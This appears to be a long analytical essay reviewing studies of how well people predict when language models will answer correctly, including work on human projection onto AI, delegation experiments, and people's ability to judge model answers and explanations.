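People's estimated belief that a model will answer a second question correctly depends on the model only through its answer to the first. This belief is therefore higher on average for a better model, which answers more first questions correctly, because each correct answer raises it slightly. If that increase has little to do with whether the model will get the second question right, belief rises on the questions the model gets wrong as well as on those it gets right.

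The invented figures from earlier, 64% belief after a right first answer and 59% after a wrong one, are enough to produce the published pattern. If the first answer carries no information about the second, average belief is 0.76 × 64% + 0.24 × 59% = 62.8% for a model that is right 76% of the time, and 60.9% for one that is right 38% of the time. At the 99% threshold, the stronger model then scores 0.380 and the weaker one 0.392, compared with published scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca. At the 50% threshold, they score 0.567 and 0.474, compared with published scores of 0.569 and 0.466.

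The beliefs and accuracies were chosen to fit these numbers, so the match shows only that the reversal doesn't require people to overestimate strong models. A population that estimated every model's accuracy at a little over 60%, and shifted that estimate by five points depending on one answer, would also produce it.

Vafa and colleagues could reasonably reply that people gave the answers GPT-4 got wrong a 63% chance of being correct, which would be dangerous in a hospital whatever they thought about the rest. But people gave about 61% to the answers Alpaca got wrong, and Alpaca got at least twice as many wrong. The danger comes from poor discrimination, meaning people can't tell where a model will fail, and the figures give little sign that this is worse for GPT-4.

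### Whether 500 pairs are enough

Vafa and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, but a rough calculation suggests that the 0.013 gap between Alpaca and GPT-4 could easily be chance. When α is 99, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers. Of the 500 pairs, GPT-4 would have about 120 wrong answers and Alpaca, if it was right 38% of the time, about 310. If beliefs on those pairs had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.15 × √(1/120 + 1/310) = 0.016, which is larger than the gap itself.

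But the estimated beliefs seem to vary much less than that. A logarithmic score gets worse when beliefs are spread out around the same average, and GPT-4's cross-entropy is so close to that of a constant forecast that the standard deviation can hardly be more than 0.03. The standard error is then about 0.003, a quarter of the gap. All the models also faced the same questions, so some of the chance variation in which questions were drawn affects both scores equally and cancels out. If Alpaca also missed every question GPT-4 missed, and beliefs about the two models were the same on those questions, the standard error would be closer to 0.002.

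So chance in which pairs were drawn probably doesn't fully explain the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca. The differences of 0.002 and 0.003 that put GPT-4 below Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5 are much less certain. These comparisons don't account for errors in BERT's predictions or the survey averages, which would remain however many pairs Vafa and colleagues drew.

### The claim about deployment

According to the paper's abstract, more capable models "can do worse on the instances people choose to use them for", but the scores don't measure this. Vafa and colleagues drew the pairs uniformly at random and counted every one, whether or not anyone would have given the model that question. The results don't include human-deployed performance, the quantity their theory is about.

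If the estimated beliefs cluster around 63% with a spread of 3 percentage points, nearly all of them are above 50% and none are near 90%. A person with a threshold of 50% would hand almost everything to the model, so its accuracy in use would be its ordinary accuracy, which is about 76% for GPT-4 and less than 50% for Alpaca. A person with a threshold of 90% or more would hand over nothing. Alpaca would not have served these people better than GPT-4 at any threshold in the published results.

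Real respondents may be different, because averaging removes the people who were 99% sure, and they are the ones who would hand work to a model when mistakes are serious. A researcher could use the released survey data to check this. They could take the responses with a posterior belief above some high threshold, keep those in which the respondent saw the result that a given model produces on the first question, and measure how often that model gets the second question right. If GPT-4 did worse than Alpaca on that subset, that would directly support the claim in the abstract.

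Later work tends to repeat the claim without this qualification. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a paper on predicting models' results from the demands of each question, cites the survey as showing that people overestimate language models, particularly larger ones in high-stakes contexts.

A field experiment described by Gans also supports the general worry that a capable model can do harm when people trust it in the wrong place. AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. But the experiment compared work with and without AI, so it can't show that people would have been safer with a weaker model.

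Evidence on one possible mechanism gives the theory weaker support. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants bid to use an AI tool that made errors on either easy or hard tasks. People who can do hard tasks can do easy ones, so the researchers expected errors on easy tasks to make the tool seem less predictable and lower the bids. Bids did not differ significantly between the two groups. In exploratory analyses, the effect was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

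### Models since GPT-4

All eight models have since been superseded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines benchmark results into a single index of capability, lists eight newer models that successively held the record, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No published study appears to have repeated the scoring with models from 2025 or 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists three papers by Vafa from 2025, but judging by their titles, none repeats the scoring.

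A more capable model's failures are not necessarily easier to predict. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they themselves would succeed at, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

The ranking at the 99% threshold could change even if people kept forming their beliefs about models in the same way. Under the invented rule of 64% after a right answer and 59% after a wrong one, the score at that threshold falls as accuracy rises, reaches its lowest point at an accuracy of about 77%, and then climbs, because a very accurate model makes so few mistakes that its right answers begin to affect the score again. GPT-4, with an accuracy of about 76%, is almost exactly at the lowest point. A model that was right on 95% of the questions would score 0.41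 and beat all eight models.

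## Predicting a person and predicting a model

People also misjudge each other. If the respondents who misjudged GPT-4 would have misjudged a classmate just as badly, their errors are not evidence of anything peculiar to language models. Researchers can check this by adding a person arm, in which people predict how another person will do on the same kind of question.

### The same beliefs about two kinds of answer

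In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a small study of human answers. It covered two of the 79 tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles about three objects. Fifteen people on Prolific gave 300 answers in total, and language models answered questions from the same two tasks. A separate survey followed the format of the main one, but respondents were told that some answers came from AI systems and some from humans, but not which were which.

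With only two tasks to cover, Vafa and colleagues could use the beliefs people stated on 585 pairs of questions instead of BERT's estimates. They sorted the posterior beliefs into three bands (0–30%, 30–70% and 70–100%) and measured how often the answers in each band were right. People's answers matched respondents' expectations more often than models' answers did, both when respondents expected a wrong answer and when they expected a right one. People's accuracy rose with respondents' confidence in a right answer, while the relationship was less clear for models.

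Vafa and colleagues describe this as better calibration about people, though a link between confidence and accuracy reflects discrimination at least as much as calibration. They limit the conclusion to these questions, models and respondents.

Without labels, respondents don't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. Unless something in the answers gives the source away, they have to apply the same rule to both, so the gap must come from the answers.

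In an invented example, respondents give 100 questions a 90% chance of a right answer and another 100 questions a 20% chance. People get 90 of the first set right and 20 of the second, while a model gets 80 of each. The respondents' predictions are perfectly calibrated for people, with an AUC of 0.85. For the model, the same predictions have an AUC of 0.5, even though it got 160 questions right and people got 110. Both results match the published pattern. The respondents accurately judge which questions are hard for people, but the model's accuracy doesn't vary with that difficulty, so the pattern can arise without any mistaken idea about machines in general.

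With only two tasks, though, the whole result could depend on the contrast between them, and another pair might have shown no gap. If the logic puzzles were easy for people and hard for the models, and chemistry was the reverse, respondents could have predicted people well just by noticing which task a question came from.

MIT's announcement described the finding more broadly than the data support. It stated that people are good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting language models, but the comparison rests on these two tasks alone. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), an experiment on predicting a model's economic choices, summarizes the earlier work just as broadly.

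### Why failing an easy problem looks so bad

A larger study, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), proposes that the gap arises because people judge an AI as they would a student, and assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection.

They start with how people judge other people, using an "ability model" from item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. A person with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability p(θ, δ), which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and that failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

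Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak students solve 80% and 20%. An observer who sees one result and applies Bayes' rule should reach these conclusions:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the student is strong | Chance that the student solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
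| An easy problem solved | 55% | 42% |
| A hard problem solved | 75% | 50% |
| An easy problem failed | 9% | 24% |
| A hard problem failed | 33% | 33% |

An easy problem solved is hardly news, while an easy problem failed is close to a verdict. (In the paper, the formal condition for failures seems to be printed the wrong way round, and would make failing the hard problem the more damaging result. The standard curves of item response theory satisfy the version given here, and Dreyfuss and Raux's own predictions depend on it.)

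Projection comes in when the observer applies this reasoning to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she assigns to a problem for the AI as

λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

where δᴴ is the problem's difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 1 she treats the AI exactly like a person. If the AI's results have nothing to do with human difficulty, she is wrong to distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because a failure on an easy problem is then no more informative than a failure on a hard one.

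The formula also describes a reasonable way to predict an AI one knows little about. Dreyfuss and Raux derive it by assuming that a person starts with a guess that the AI resembles people and combines it with a vague impression of what is hard for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1. Because projection can be reasonable in this way, they take no position on whether it is an error.

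### School mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Many of the problems were not available online, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen them in training. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults on Prolific who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92%, with an average of about 42 answers per problem. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 each problem once.

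The researchers then asked one group of 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen participant had solved a problem, and another group of 911 to predict whether ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers didn't mention difficulty to either. Each person tried to solve ten problems and gave a prediction for each as a percentage. More accurate predictions raised the chance of winning a fixed cash prize, so people did best by reporting what they really believed. The 79-task survey had instead paid a flat fee.

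| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief | 64% | 80% |
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Belief on the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Belief on the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in belief for each extra point of human difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Share of beliefs that were exactly 100% | 14% | 43% |

On average, people were nearly right about how well both a person and ChatGPT would do, but they misjudged which problems ChatGPT would fail. If 10% more people got a problem wrong, belief that ChatGPT would solve it was about 3 points lower. ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

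Dreyfuss and Raux report a slope of −0.001 (standard error 0.001) for ChatGPT's own results. They count success as 0 or 1, so this is about −0.1 (standard error 0.1) in the table's units. ChatGPT may have done slightly worse on problems that are hard for people, though by much less than people expected.

The people who predicted other people made the opposite mistake and underestimated the effect of difficulty. Difficulty is the share of people who fail, so a random person's success rate falls by exactly one point for each extra point of difficulty. The correct slope is therefore −1, but their predictions had a slope of −0.65. Their error in slope (0.35) is at least as large as the error about ChatGPT (between 0.2 and 0.3). Random error in the difficulty scores flattens the slope slightly, but far too little to explain the gap.

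Dreyfuss and Raux find that people's beliefs predicted human results much better than they predicted ChatGPT's. People were better at discrimination, or telling which problems were more likely to be solved, when predicting humans, but the experiment doesn't show that they were better calibrated. Their advantage arises partly because human results are easier to predict from the question. Almost everyone solves some of these problems and almost no one solves others, so even a forecaster whose predictions differ far too little between easy and hard problems ranks them correctly. The feature people relied on was nearly useless for predicting ChatGPT's results.

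The shallower slope for ChatGPT may mean that people partly understood this, or only that they pictured ChatGPT as a good student. Even easy problems separate good students from each other very little. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person, they found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

The last row of the table is relevant to the claim that capable models cause false confidence, because it shows the kind of certainty that averaging hid in the 79-task study. Participants gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of being right in 43% of their predictions, though only 3% of participants did so every time. Someone who used ChatGPT whenever they were at least 99% sure it would be right would have given it more than two in five of the problems. If its accuracy on those problems was close to its average, about 18% of the answers would have been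 wrong.

### One result, easy or hard

In the last part of the experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the table of inferences directly. Each participant predicted success on a hard problem, saw the result on a different problem, and predicted again. They randomly assigned each participant to see an easy problem solved, a hard problem solved, an easy problem failed, or a hard problem failed.

People reacted to ChatGPT much as the ability model predicts. Success on a hard problem raised their belief more than success on an easy one, by about 13 points for ChatGPT and 16 for a person, based on the reported slopes. Failing an easy problem lowered belief more than failing a hard one, by about 5 points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. The human failure groups had only 114 people, so the gap between 5 and 11 could well be due to chance.

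Vafa and colleagues had suggested something similar from a few examples, such as the pair of questions on colour and chemistry. Dreyfuss and Raux's evidence is much stronger because they controlled the difficulty of the problem that people saw, though it covers only mathematics. They also suggest that if people think of, for example, mathematical and literary ability as largely separate, the ability model explains why most random pairs in the 79-task survey changed nothing.

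### Sixty rounds of feedback

A single result is weak evidence, and people might stop projecting once they have seen a model at work. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection might persist, because it affects which evidence people collect and how they interpret it.

In their theory, a person who projects completely never settles on using an AI for only one of two types of problem. If she sees it beat humans on hard problems, she infers that it is more able than humans and so must beat them on easy problems too. If it does worse than humans on the problems she gives it, she stops using it altogether. Not using the AI can also become permanent, because she then sees nothing that would correct her pessimism.

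To test this, they built a situation in which splitting the work between people and the AI was best. People solved 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times, 30 for each colour, whether to give a problem to a random human or to the AI, and saw the result each time. They then made a final choice for ten more problems of each colour.

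Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others dealt with a "black box" that had none of these features. The AI's success rates were the same for both groups.

| | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI everything | 34% | 15% |
| Gave the AI only the hard problems (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

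The 34% and 15% come from two presentations of the same AI, so they measure how a human-like appearance affects over-adoption, not the difference between trusting an AI and trusting a person. The black box also lowered people's expectations in general, which could reduce adoption by itself, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations.

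The groups are small, and the difference in over-adoption is about 20 people against 9. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, which makes that result more credible. But people in the earlier sample did not make the best choice more often with the black box, so the evidence for better decisions comes only from the second, smaller sample. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the earlier result to participants who had misjudged which colour was harder, and they told people in the second sample that blue problems were grade-school level and green ones high-school level.

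More than half of the people who worked with Morgan split the problems correctly, which someone who projected completely would never do. Projection seems to slow learning for a substantial minority, but most people still seem able to learn from feedback.

Over-adoption did only modest harm in this case. Over the final 20 problems, splitting the work gives an expected 14.4 right answers, giving everything to the AI gives 13.2, and using only humans gives 10.1, so not using the AI at all was the bigger risk. Human-deployed performance would not reveal either mistake, because the AI's accuracy was 66% on whatever problems people gave it. Measuring the loss requires a comparison with what a human would have done with the same problem.

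### Mistakes a person would not make

People can apply human standards of difficulty to a machine, and also human standards of similarity. A shop assistant who mishears a question might answer a closely related one, but a customer would wonder about him if his answer were about something else entirely.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to the user's question in a stock of prepared questions and shows the answer to that match, which humans have already checked. Its typical mistake is therefore to give sound advice on the wrong subject.

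They selected five pairs of exchanges from real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. Parents rated how likely a reasonable human would have been to misunderstand the question in that way, and the two answers in each pair differed on this rating. In one pair, both users asked which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey told one user where in the car to install the seat and told the other which baby food was best.

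The main experiment had 905 participants, all parents or people expecting or trying to have a child. Each saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. The useless answers were more reasonable mistakes for one group and stranger mistakes for the other. The fall in people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy was 80% larger after the strange mistakes, and the fall in trust was 75% larger. At the end, 39% of the group that saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the group that saw reasonable ones. In the next three weeks, about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-mistakes group used Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group.

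The effect on beliefs is clear, and the link choice shows that it extends to behaviour. It is harder to establish whether people were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey always shows the closest match by its own measure of similarity and that most of its answers are highly useful, but a user who has seen five answers doesn't know that. Such a user might reasonably take a baby-food answer to a car-seat question as a sign of a poor matching system. Testing whether strange mistakes are in fact a bad sign would require data on chatbots of varying quality. The experiment also had no group that saw a human adviser make the same mistakes, so it can't show whether people judge a chatbot more harshly than a human, more leniently, or by the same standard.

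### Changing nothing but the label

People may also treat the same record differently depending on whose it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked after each sequence whether they would "count on" the next outcome being a success. Some participants learned that the outcomes came from stock-market predictions by an AI (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot), some that they came from predictions by a human forecaster, and some that they came from rolls of dice.

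The design pairs each sequence of outcomes with its opposite. If 1 is a success and 0 a failure, 11110101 has six successes, while 00001010 repeats and switches in the same places but has only two. The researchers measure the weight people give to past success by how much more often they count on the next outcome after the first sequence than after the second. Herold and colleagues found that people gave past success the most weight when the source was human and the least when it was dice, with the AI in between.

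People also expected streaks to reverse when they thought the source was dice, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. They reacted much less to streaks from the AI and the human forecaster, and Herold and colleagues could not detect a difference between the two. They conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human".

The unlabelled survey by Vafa and colleagues could not have picked up this effect. If people take a machine's success as weaker evidence than the same success by a person, they will be slower to recognize that a good model is good, even if its errors are exactly like a person's. But the experiment doesn't show which reaction is right. Stock prices are hard for anyone to predict, and the participants saw only successes and failures, with no questions whose difficulty they could judge.

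In a final stage, Herold and colleagues told participants that they had done well or badly and let them choose a human or an AI for one more round. The feedback affected their choice in much the same way whether they had been watching a human or an AI.

### Questions with no correct answer

Many decisions that people might leave to an AI agent, such as how to reply to a client's email or how much risk to take with their savings, have no single right answer, but people can still predict what a model will do. He et al. ask people to predict what the model will choose instead of whether it will be right, and measure the distance between the prediction and the model's actual choice.

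In January 2025, 300 Americans on Prolific made nine economic decisions with small amounts of real money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received, and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. They didn't know the chatbot was GPT-4o. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other participants' choices instead of the chatbot's.

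| Decision | People's own average | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average | Own average, person arm | Prediction for other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
| Cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Number chosen when the aim is to guess two thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

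The predictions for GPT-4o are close to what people chose themselves and far from what GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o was more generous than people but much less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, a combination hardly anyone would have guessed from knowing how humans behave.

He and colleagues measure this with a score that is 0 when the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 when it equals the model's. The scores range from 0.08 to 0.20. The score ignores direction, which makes the predictions for the bet look more accurate than they were. People bet 32 tokens on average and GPT-4o bet 12. The average prediction for GPT-4o was 36, which scores 0.15 even though it is further from GPT-4o's bet than the human average is.

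Individual participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. The slope relating participants' own choices to their predictions ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the nine decisions. Participants might just have repeated their earlier answers, so He and colleagues included a decision they had not faced before, about sharing 200 tokens. People who had been generous in the earlier problems expected GPT-4o to be generous here too, while participants' attitudes to risk had little bearing on their predictions.

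Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o. On average, the slope for GPT-4o was 0.87 times the slope for humans. Yet predictions about people were far more accurate, as the last two columns of the table show. He et al. are cautious about comparing the two groups of participants, which took part eight months apart and differed in age and other ways. But the errors for GPT-4o are so much larger that these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who starts from their own choice and adjusts a little will be roughly right about the average person but wrong about anything that behaves differently.

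He and colleagues also show how projection could make a better model worse in use, even without the adversarially chosen questions in the theorem by Vafa and colleagues. Suppose a person can either study a decision carefully, which takes effort, or follow a rule of thumb, which loses her 1 point on average. If she lets a model decide, she loses the square of the distance between its choice and the best choice for her. A model that is off by 6 therefore loses her 36 points. But if she sees only a fifth of the gap, the top of the range in the experiment, she thinks the model is off by 1.2 and would lose her 1.44, so she keeps the decision. If the developer then improves the model so that it is off by only 4, she thinks it is off by 0.8 and would lose her 0.64. She now hands it every decision that would take more than 0.64 points' worth of effort to study, and loses 16 points on each.

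The numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the model is still much worse than the rule of thumb after the improvement. But the example shows how a reversal could happen to an ordinary user who acts sensibly on her beliefs.

### Unfamiliar systems or unfamiliar mistakes

People may predict models badly because they haven't had much practice, or because models fail where a person wouldn't. If the problem is lack of practice, their predictions should improve over time as they gain experience with models.

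General experience with AI has so far shown little sign of helping people predict it. In the study by He and colleagues, people who used generative AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than the rest. They projected slightly less, but the difference was well within chance, and people who had used a text chatbot at all projected slightly more than those who had not. These comparisons are between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't, and writing emails with a chatbot doesn't teach people how it would behave in a prisoner's dilemma. The 60 rounds of delegation are a better test because participants saw results on the problems they had to decide about. Most of them learned, but a third of those working with "Morgan" still delegated too much to it.

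The results for predicting people suggest that the explanation lies in the errors themselves. Respondents who judged unlabelled answers knew nothing about the 15 people who gave some of them, and had seen only one answer from each source before making a prediction. They were as unfamiliar with those people as with the models, but still predicted the people better. In the economic decisions, respondents projected at least as much when they predicted humans, and were still accurate. In both cases they had a general picture of how people behave, which fit the people but not the models.

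Both explanations are needed, because expecting a model to perform like a person is harmless if it fails where people fail, and an odd pattern of failure does no harm to someone who knows the pattern. But they suggest different remedies. A developer could make a model's mistakes more like human ones by making it more reliable on tasks that are easy for people, as Dreyfuss and Raux recommend. Or a company could tell users where the model fails, and present it in a way that doesn't invite comparison with a person.

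### What newer models might change

ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when Dreyfuss and Raux published the 2025 version of their paper, and they say they are not using its results to make a general claim about AI and human difficulty. To argue that the mismatch persists in better systems, they cite work from 2023 and 2024 on AI assistants and agents that failed at computer tasks most people find simple. The systems in those studies are also several generations old.

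Higher accuracy would change the effect of projection, even if people's beliefs stayed the same. If a model solved 99% of the school problems at every level of difficulty, as current models may well do, people who expected 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest would underestimate it by 9 points on the easiest and 34 on the hardest. In the delegation experiment, the best choice would then be to give the AI every problem, and people who kept the easy ones for humans would be making a mistake.

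On harder tasks, where models still fail, it matters which questions they get wrong. A model that solved 95% of the problems that are easy for people and 65% of the hard ones would match people's existing beliefs about ChatGPT quite closely, so projection would predict its performance well. If a model had the same overall accuracy but failed at random, people would predict its performance no better than before. Because overall accuracy is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires comparing the model's errors with human difficulty question by question, which numerical measures of jaggedness attempt to do.

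Scattered failures also become harder to learn about as they become rarer. If a model fails 2% of the time, regardless of which tasks it fails, someone who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. With ChatGPT 3.5, which failed 18% of the school problems, the chance was about 2%.

People's tendency to project their own preferences onto a model may be the most durable of these effects. He and colleagues expect newer models to come closer to what people predict on average. But if a cautious person and a bold one ask the same model the same question and each expects it to share their taste, at least one of them will be wrong, however good the model is, unless it adapts to each of them. Even then, they would probably overestimate how much it had adapted.

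## Expected difficulty before an answer and judged correctness after it

In most of the experiments so far, people made their predictions before seeing the model's answer. Someone who uses a model also reads its answer, which gives them a second chance to catch a mistake. A benchmark could therefore record both how well people foresee a failure from the question alone and how well they spot one from the answer. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Few people can unscramble a 16-letter anagram, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters.

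### How an error gets past both checks

Suppose a user has 1,000 questions, and the model would get 800 right and 200 wrong. Half of the 200 errors are on questions that look hard and half on questions that look easy. The user can withhold the hard-looking questions, which avoids 100 errors but also loses some right answers. She can also check the answers she gets, and on average she would spot 60% of the 200 errors.

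| What the user does | Wrong answers she accepts |
|---|---|
| Hands over everything and checks nothing | 200 |
| Keeps back the hard-looking questions and checks nothing | 100 |
| Hands over everything and spots 60% of the errors | 80 |
| Does both, and spots 60% of errors on either kind of question | 40 |
| Does both, but spots 90% of errors on hard-looking questions and 30% on easy-looking ones | 70 |
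| Does both, but spots 30% of errors on hard-looking questions and 90% on easy-looking ones | 10 |

In each of the last three rows, she foresees half of the failures and could spot 60% of all errors, yet the number of errors she accepts ranges from 10 to 70. That number depends on how well she spots the errors she didn't foresee. Researchers can't work this out from the two averages alone, so they need both judgements on the same questions.

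### Questions that look easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied both expected difficulty and judged correctness. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The questions came from five areas, and the models received each question in 15 wordings. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning the model gave no real answer.

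In the first of two surveys on Prolific, people judged how difficult the questions were. Zhou and colleagues used these judgments to score every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

| Area | Task | Expected human failure on the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 35% to 99% |
| Anagrams | Turn 3 to 20 jumbled letters into a word | 18% to 97% |
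| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 92% to nearly 100% |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 37% to nearly 100% |
| Transforming text | For example, shorten the talks in an agenda or list a patient's drugs | 39% to 65% |

The scale describes how hard people expect questions to be for other people, so it can predict a model's failures only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model. This was true to some extent. Accuracy fell as expected human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But Dreyfuss and Raux found little sign of this link for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics. The scale's wider range of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. A 100-digit sum gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than a 2-digit one, while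 fourth-grade and high-school problems may not differ as much in difficulty for a model.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of human-expected difficulty below which a model made almost no errors, and they rarely found one. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any area, after allowing for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

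"Easy" can just mean among the easiest questions in that area. In geography, people expected 92% of humans to fail a question about the largest city near Toronto, so a model that gets it wrong has hardly failed an easy-looking question. The anagrams are better evidence, because people expected only 18% to be unable to turn "efe" into a word, and GPT models still made mistakes on short anagrams.

### Wrong answers that people accept

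In the second survey, people saw models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer as correct. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. People could recognize hard questions, but they didn't reject answers to them more often, even though more of those answers were wrong.

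Poor checking of hard questions would matter less if people didn't give those questions to a model, as in the last row of the first table. The surveys recorded expected difficulty and judged correctness, but not which questions people would have given to a model, so they can't show how many errors people would neither avoid nor catch. Most participants also weren't experts. A chemist who asks a model about a reaction should be better at spotting a wrong answer than a random person on Prolific.

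The paper's title refers mostly to a change in how models fail. Early models often produced no usable answer, while later ones, trained to follow instructions, nearly always gave a plausible one. In an invented example, an old model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, 20 incorrectly and 60 not at all. A new model answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, so it is three times as accurate but gives twice as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points, as in the earlier scoring example, and the user accepts every answer, the old model scores 20 − 20c and the new one 60 − 40c. The new one scores higher when c is below 2.

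Zhou and colleagues describe correct and avoidant answers together as "prudent", which gives the early models too much credit because much of their avoidance was text that didn't address the question. A user would notice such text immediately, so it makes sense to count it separately from plausible errors, but it doesn't mean that the early models could detect which questions they couldn't answer correctly.

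### What has changed since those models

The error rates are out of date. The study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, and a model that can run a short program can add two 100-digit numbers exactly. Newer work is relevant to parts of the argument but doesn't repeat the two surveys. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on structured exam questions, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions that required Bayesian probability or involved changing scientific knowledge.

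A pattern like that could help people foresee failures, since a user can learn not to ask a model about probability. But models from different families also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which makes errors harder to spot. A user who checks one model's answer by asking another may get the same mistake from both.

*Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models used to automate assessment in medical education, describes the opposite kind of failure. Several models were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on one or more of three runs. A missing result is easy to spot, but nobody could have predicted it from the task, because the same model completed the same task on another run.

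### What a reader can tell from an explanation

Zhou and colleagues compared people's judgements with the right answers. Comparing them with the model's own confidence shows whether the model has information about its mistakes that its users never receive. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines two gaps between people's confidence and the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

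The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice questions each, and GPT-4o mini on 336 trivia questions. For multiple choice, a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants never saw these numbers. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

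In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The last column below uses only the second experiment's ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
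|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

For GPT-3.5 with ordinary explanations, both gaps are about 0.16. People's AUC was 0.59, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even when they could see the answer and the reasoning. The model's confidence was a much better guide to whether the same answers were correct. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers than the rest.

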